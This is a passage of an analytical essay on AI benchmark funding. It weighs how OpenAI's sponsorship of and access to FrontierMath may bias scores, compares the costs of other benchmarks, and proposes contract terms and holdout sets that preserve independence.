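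METR paid for MirrorCode and helped develop it (Rein, 2026, *MirrorCode*). METR takes no cash from AI companies, so two nonprofits built this hard benchmark without a developer commissioning it. Its main cost was engineers' time, and a software engineer is easier to find than a specialist in an obscure branch of number theory.

The tests can be expensive to run. The gotree attempt cost $251 and took 14 hours, and one attempt at a larger program cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Epoch's leaderboard uses 30 tasks with three attempts at each, so testing one model would cost about $22,600 if the average attempt cost as much as the gotree one. Using harder programs would raise this cost, even if the new programs were free.

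Models had mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release, but larger programs kept the benchmark useful. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score at release, 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Clark (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI research.

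A high score doesn't show that a model could take over a programmer's job, because the model has the original program as an exact specification, while customers rarely know exactly what they want. Models were also probably trained on the source code of many of these programs. Epoch screened for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they seemed to remember. Memorization therefore doesn't explain most of the results, but it may have helped. Epoch's estimate that gotree would take a person 2 to 17 weeks is a guess, because nobody has paid an engineer to try.

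The games in ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, are hard because they are unfamiliar. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by playing, and the game itself registers success. The ARC Prize Foundation needs game designers and programmers, but not professors, because it measures models against what untrained people can do. The best score rose from below 1% in March 2026 to 99.9% by September, so a benchmark that needs no expert knowledge can be extremely hard at first and still be nearly solved within six months. The Foundation can design new games, but they would have to be hard for models in some new way. Such games also can't test whether a model knows medicine or law.

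### Credit and prizes as pay

*Humanity's Last Exam* used experts, but the writers of most of its questions received only the chance of co-authorship. Balunovic and colleagues nonetheless cite its $500,000 prize pool as an example of the prohibitive cost of such benchmarks.

Credit also attracts people to test the models. The two people who first got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve one of Epoch's open problems could co-author any resulting paper with the mathematician who contributed the problem. First Proof's contributors have another motive, since many of their lemmas will appear in their own papers anyway.

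Co-authorship is worth much more to some experts than to others. A postdoc in physics may need publications to get a job, but a tax lawyer who bills $500 an hour gains little from being one of hundreds of names on an AI paper. A benchmark that rewards contributors with co-authorship therefore tends to be full of academic questions, as *Humanity's Last Exam* is.

Rewarding people for stumping models also creates a risk of errors. Suppose a contributor submits ten questions, one of them with a wrong answer, and good models answer eight of the other nine correctly. The filter removes those eight, leaving one hard question and the one with the wrong answer. To catch the mistake, reviewers need at least as much expertise as the contributor. Money doesn't solve this problem, since FrontierMath's paid questions also contained errors.

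### Where builders still need to pay experts

These methods work best when a program can check the answer. In mathematics and software, builders can already get very hard tasks without commissioning them, and a modest grant can fund a lot of work. So the argument that a benchmark needs a developer's money is weakest in FrontierMath's own field, at least now that models can help write the questions. Unlike free sources, though, a commission provides hundreds of private problems with checkable answers, all available at once and usable for every new model.

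Medicine, law and office work are much harder to cover this way. Plenty of tasks arise anyway in these fields too, since courts publish new decisions every week and hospitals see new patients every day. But no program can tell whether a legal memo is sound or a treatment plan is sensible. A builder could ask models to predict how a court will rule, which is easy to check, but this wouldn't test whether they can argue a case well. A good lawyer may expect to lose and still need to write the best possible argument. Using patients' records also raises privacy problems.

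Suppose a builder takes 100 recent court cases at no cost and asks five models to write a memo on each. If two lawyers each spend an hour grading every memo at $100 an hour, the grading will cost $100,000. Each new model will cost another $20,000 to grade, and the lawyers may well disagree about which memo is best.

Automatic graders could reduce this cost. The judgments of OpenAI's grader for the office tasks in GDPval matched those of human experts almost as often as the experts' judgments matched one another. But a benchmark builder who relied on it would be using OpenAI's software to grade OpenAI's own models and those of its rivals.

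## A benchmark that exists against one that is trusted

A developer's money is worth taking if people learn more from the benchmark it pays for than they would have learned otherwise. Nobody has measured how much readers discount a sponsored score, but simple arithmetic shows how biased the score would have to be before readers were better off without the sponsor. The answer depends on what they would have had instead. If Epoch had turned OpenAI down, the public might have had no FrontierMath, a smaller or later one, or only the tests that developers build themselves.

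### What the public would have had instead

Having no outside benchmark would probably have been the worst outcome. *AI co-mathematician* (2026), a paper on a Google DeepMind system in which AI agents help mathematicians with research, reports results on two sets of hard problems, Google's internal benchmark and Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Without FrontierMath, readers would have had to rely much more on Google's own test. OpenAI's access to FrontierMath couldn't have helped Google's system, so it doesn't make Google's score less believable.

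A smaller independent benchmark would have been better than nothing, but small tests provide limited information. First Proof's June 2026 round had ten problems and four entrants, which Scientific American lists as OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 Pro and three academic systems. It couldn't rank the AI companies, because only one had its own model in the test. A score on ten problems is also imprecise. If a model would solve 25% of such problems in the long run, the standard error of its score on ten is about 14 percentage points.

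A later benchmark might have missed most of the progress it was meant to track. The Tier 4 problem set dates from July 1, 2025, and OpenAI reported a score of 98% on it 14 months later. If another funder had taken a year longer to produce the same problems, they would have been useful for about two months. The builder could have tested older models afterward, as Epoch did for several models after revising FrontierMath in 2026, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. But those scores would have come too late to inform decisions in 2025.

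### The benchmarks OpenAI builds itself

OpenAI's own researchers designed GDPval, its benchmark of office tasks, and ran the tests. They released 220 of the 1,320 tasks and withheld the rest. The professionals who graded the answers weren't told which came from a model and which from a human expert.

Patwardhan and colleagues report that on OpenAI's own test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 matched or beat the human expert 47.6% of the time, more often than any other model they tested, including GPT-5. They even ran Claude through Anthropic's app so that it could use its best tools for making files. The comparison wasn't perfectly blind, since Grok's answers sometimes included its name, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a developer will always rig its own test.

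*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI benchmark for physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI worked with 42 former olympiad medalists and team coaches on the short questions, and with 45 scientists on the research tasks. It released 160 of more than 700 questions and withheld the rest to check whether later models had learned the public ones. During development, OpenAI discarded or changed questions that its internal models could answer, so Wang and colleagues expect the results to be biased against those models.

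GPT-5.2 came first on the olympiad questions with 77%, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and the other reasoning models at "high." GPT-5.2's score rose from 67.5% to 77.1% across its settings, so the choice of setting could easily explain the one-point lead. Google may not have offered an equivalent to "xhigh." OpenAI also used its own GPT-5 to grade every answer.

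Anyone can rerun the public questions with other settings and another grader, which isn't possible with FrontierMath's private problems. The weakness of a benchmark like this is that OpenAI decides whether to publish it. If a developer built ten benchmarks and published the six whose results it liked, readers couldn't tell. But Epoch could publish OpenAI's FrontierMath scores even if OpenAI disliked them.

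### How much bias a larger benchmark can carry

Suppose an independent builder can afford to make 50 problems, and OpenAI will pay for 300 but wants to see them. If an OpenAI model would solve 25% of all problems of this kind, the standard error of its score on *n* of them is √(0.25 × 0.75/*n*), which is 6.1 percentage points for 50 problems and 2.5 for 300. But letting OpenAI see the problems may raise its model's score by an unknown amount.

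Readers can subtract their best guess of this bias. Let *b* be the standard deviation of what remains, or roughly how far off their guess is likely to be. If the bias is unrelated to the sampling error, the total error on the sponsored benchmark is √(2.5² + *b*²). The two benchmarks are equally informative about OpenAI's model when

2.5² + *b*² = 6.12²

so *b*² = 37.5 − 6.25 = 31.25, and *b* is about 5.6 points. A reader who thinks that access is worth anything from 0 to 19 points, with every value equally likely, is about this uncertain.

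The next table shows the same calculation for other amounts of uncertainty. Its last column gives the number of independent problems that would be as informative as a sponsored benchmark of unlimited size.

| Access might add | *b* | Total error with 300 sponsored problems | Independent problems worth as much | Independent problems worth as much as unlimited sponsored ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
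| Nothing | 0 | 2.5 points | 300 | Unlimited |
| 0 to 7 points | 2 | 3.2 points | 183 | 469 |
| 0 to 19 points | 5.6 | 6.1 points | 50 | 60 |
| 0 to 35 points | 10 | 10.3 points | 18 | 19 |

Adding problems reduces the sampling error but not the bias. When *b* is 5.6, readers would learn no more about the sponsor's model from a million problems it paid for than from 60 independent ones. Adding problems doesn't reduce the bias in Esposito and Zhang's model of benchmark scores either.

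Choosing the row that fits FrontierMath takes judgment. In the earlier example, picking the best of 20 versions of a model would add at most about 5 points, and there is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, so 0 to 7 points seems a reasonable guess. The sponsored benchmark would then be worth 183 independent problems. But the direct evidence is weaker than that guess suggests, because GPT-5.4 Pro's results on Tiers 1–3 left the advantage from having solutions uncertain by about 7.5 points. A reader with no other evidence should prefer the 50 independent problems.

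The result also depends on how small the independent benchmark would have been. By the earlier cost estimate, $200,000 would have paid for about 108 problems, which gives a standard error of 4.2 points. The sponsored benchmark is then better only if *b* is below 3.3. So someone who believes Epoch could have raised $200,000 elsewhere should be much less tolerant of access than someone who believes it could have raised $100,000.

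All of this concerns OpenAI's own score. OpenAI's access doesn't raise Google's or Anthropic's scores, so all 300 problems are useful for judging those companies' models. If both companies' models score around 25% and their sampling errors are independent, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 3.5 percentage points with 300 problems and 8.7 with 50.

A comparison between OpenAI and Google does contain the bias. With *b* at 5.6, the error in the gap is √(2.5² + 2.5² + 5.6²), or 6.6 points, which is still smaller than 8.7. So the sponsored benchmark is better for this comparison too, if readers correct for the average bias. Many won't, and then a larger benchmark can mislead them more. Suppose the two models are equally good and access adds 5 points to OpenAI's score. With 50 problems, most readers would dismiss a 5-point lead as chance. With 10,000 problems, the standard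 error of the gap is 0.6 points, so they would be almost certain that OpenAI's model was better.

A holdout set can avoid most of this trade-off. If OpenAI pays for 300 problems and never sees 50 of them, anyone who distrusts its access can use only those 50 as the small independent benchmark. But the holdout set has to be large enough to measure scores precisely. On the 20 problems that Epoch hides from OpenAI in Tier 4, the standard error at a true score of 25% is 9.7 points.

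Hidden problems are a fair test of whether access helped a model only if they are as hard as the rest. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems OpenAI could see (18%) and 10 of the 20 it couldn't (50%). Access is unlikely to have made the model worse, so the hidden problems are probably easier, which could conceal an advantage from access to the other 28.

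Epoch could check this by testing models from OpenAI's rivals, which haven't had access to either group of problems. If Google's models also score 32 points higher on the hidden problems, OpenAI's access has made no difference. If they score 45 points higher, access may be adding about 13 points to OpenAI's score on the problems it can see. With so few problems the estimate would be rough, but Epoch could combine results from many models, and it already has their answers.

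### Terms that separate the money from the harm

A builder can take a developer's money without accepting every risk that comes with it. Six contract terms do most of the work.

| Term | What it prevents | What it costs the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| The builder owns the problems | The sponsor blocking outside checks | Control over something it paid for |
| The sponsor can't see hidden problems or solutions | Tuning or choosing models with the test | Frequent in-house testing, and the chance to study its models' mistakes |
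| Rivals get the same terms | A head start for one company | Its competitive advantage |
| The builder may publish any score | The sponsor burying bad results | The risk of a bad headline |
| The funding and terms are public from the start | Contributors and readers being misled | Secrecy about its research plans, and perhaps some contributors |
| Payment doesn't depend on results | A direct reward for a high score | Nothing, if it wants an honest test |

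Giving up access would be the biggest of these sacrifices for the sponsor, but compromises are possible. For Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, OpenAI ran its ChatGPT Agent on the benchmark 16 times and Epoch graded the answers. Independent grading stops a developer from marking its own work too generously, but the developer still sees the questions and may be able to choose which runs to hand over.

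Hidden problems can still test the wrong thing. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six AI developers and 51 groups of customers. When they replaced public benchmarks with private ones, scores became a better guide to customers' satisfaction on most benchmarks but a worse one on a few. They treat this as a hypothesis because they chose many of the simulation's rules themselves.

Ownership matters mainly because of what the owner can forbid. A company that owns a benchmark but has never seen the problems can't tune its models to them, but it can still stop outsiders from checking the answers. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping live questions secret and making the procedures around them public. A sponsor's veto works against making those procedures public.

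If the sponsor does get access, the builder should at least get a written promise that the sponsor won't train on the problems. A sponsor that already intends to keep this promise gives up very little by signing it. One commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, argued that breaking a written promise would carry more legal risk for OpenAI than breaking a vague verbal agreement, for example if a whistleblower came forward.

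Two problems remain even with all six terms. The builder may still favor the sponsor in the hope of another contract. The sponsor could pay the full amount in advance and agree not to hire the builder again for two years, but the builder would also lose a client. The sponsor can still influence the benchmark's subject, too. Giving the builder the final say over tasks would help, although a developer is unlikely to order a benchmark without first agreeing on roughly what it will cover.

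### Whether a developer would still pay

Google has twice used Epoch for evaluations without getting access to the private problems. In 2025 it commissioned an evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch's staff typed in the problems themselves, with the app set not to store data or use the conversations for training, and Epoch kept editorial control. In the published report, Epoch wrote that Deep Think invented references to mathematical papers and got a grade-school word problem about delivery trucks wrong.

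Google DeepMind had Epoch test its work again in 2026, this time its AI co-mathematician. According to *AI co-mathematician*, Epoch entered the problems and collected the answers, while the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of 48 Tier 4 problems, a record at the time. So at least one developer wants independent scores enough to accept strict terms and the risk of criticism.

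But Google was getting its own system tested, probably for a fee, and hadn't paid to create the problems. There is less evidence about developers paying for a new benchmark. OpenAI funded Tier 4 even though Epoch hid 20 problems from it, but it still got 28 that no rival could see, and Epoch hasn't said whether it charged less because of the holdout. Five AI labs donated toward ARC-AGI-3 without any privileged access, which is better evidence that developers will help to build a test they can't see, although they were sharing the cost.

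Offering a benchmark to all developers on equal terms makes it harder to find a single sponsor. Suppose a benchmark costs $1 million and would be worth $400,000 to each of four developers. None would pay for it alone, because the sponsor would lose $600,000 while its rivals benefited for free. If exclusive access were worth another $700,000 to one developer, that developer would pay the full million to get it. The four could also contribute $250,000 each and gain $150,000 apiece, but someone would have to organize them and deal with any company that waited for the others to pay.

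A builder that insists on equal terms may therefore have to find several sponsors or work with a smaller budget. The other terms seem easier to get. OpenAI let Epoch publish any model's scores from the beginning, and it accepted public disclosure for Tier 4.

### What became of FrontierMath

FrontierMath kept enough of its reputation that other developers still use it. *AI co-mathematician* says systems from all the major providers are regularly tested on it. The table shows Tier 4 results for selected systems.

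| System | Developer | Private problems solved | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 5 of 48 | Run by hand by Epoch |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 6 of 48 | Run by hand by Epoch |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 15 of 48 | Run by hand by Epoch |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 18 of 48 | Run by Epoch before release |
| AI co-mathematician | Google DeepMind | 23 of 48 | Run blind by Epoch |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 40 of 41 (revised set) | Reported by OpenAI |

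The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Google DeepMind's system used its own tools and had no limit on how much text it could generate, whereas Epoch normally sets one. Still, Google took the record in May 2026 despite OpenAI's access.

Epoch then revised the benchmark. In a notice dated May 11, 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI wrote that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After human checks, the total rose to the 42% that Epoch reported in June. Epoch corrected or removed 38% of the Tier 4 problems and 43% of those in Tiers 1–3, so the hardest tier was almost as error-prone as the others. Epoch's data audit for OpenAI was probably part of this work.

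These errors may have distorted scores more than OpenAI's access did. If a third of the stored answers were wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67%. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that all the models it had tested, taken together, would probably never get past 70%. Errors in the answer key may partly explain that apparent limit.

However, the errors affected every company's models, so they did less damage to comparisons. Backlist, which relays Epoch's posts, reports that scores rose after the revision and that the rankings stayed broadly similar. The stable rankings are also modest evidence against cheating, because a model that had memorized the old answers would have repeated the wrong ones and fallen relative to other models when Epoch corrected them.

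OpenAI's September 2026 announcement gives the latest Tier 4 scores. GPT-6 Astra got 97.6%, missing one of the 41 problems. OpenAI can't see the held-out problems, so it presumably needed Epoch's help to test the model on the full set. OpenAI lists its older GPT-5.6 Sol at 83% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 73%. It lists Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 87.8%, or 36 problems, but this figure is less certain. Fortune saw three different scores for that model on OpenAI's page, which match 36, 32 and 34 problems out of 41, so they were probably its Tier 4 scores.

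The announcement also quotes Epoch's Greg Burnham, who calls the moment the "end of one era, start of another." Burnham may have meant only that the benchmark was finished. But seeing the head of an independent testing team quoted in a sponsor's advertisement can't help readers' confidence. The announcement also quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, whose praise is warmer.

### Trust or lack of an alternative

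Google's use of FrontierMath is weak evidence that it trusted OpenAI's scores. Google needed to believe only that Epoch would run the test fairly and mark the answers correctly. It also had little to lose, since a record on a benchmark that a rival paid for is more impressive than a record on Google's own. The blind test suggests that Epoch and Google preferred not to rely on Google's honesty either.

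Other users have kept the benchmark and added a warning. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) charts the scores for a general audience, with a notice that OpenAI funded the work and has exclusive access to part of it. This seems about right for a useful but not fully independent source, though readers still have to guess how much to discount OpenAI's results.

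A lack of alternatives probably explains much of the rest of FrontierMath's adoption. Few other tests had hundreds of unpublished problems at this level, and a developer that ignored FrontierMath would have made its model harder to compare with others. If a similar benchmark with no sponsor access had existed, developers' choice between the two would have shown how much they cared about independence.

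That test is unlikely to happen now, because the best models have solved almost all the Tier 4 problems and developers have to move on from them anyway. On September 1, 2026, Epoch announced FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems, and AI systems must prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget. The problems are stated in Lean and, as with Open Problems, no solutions existed for a sponsor to see in advance.
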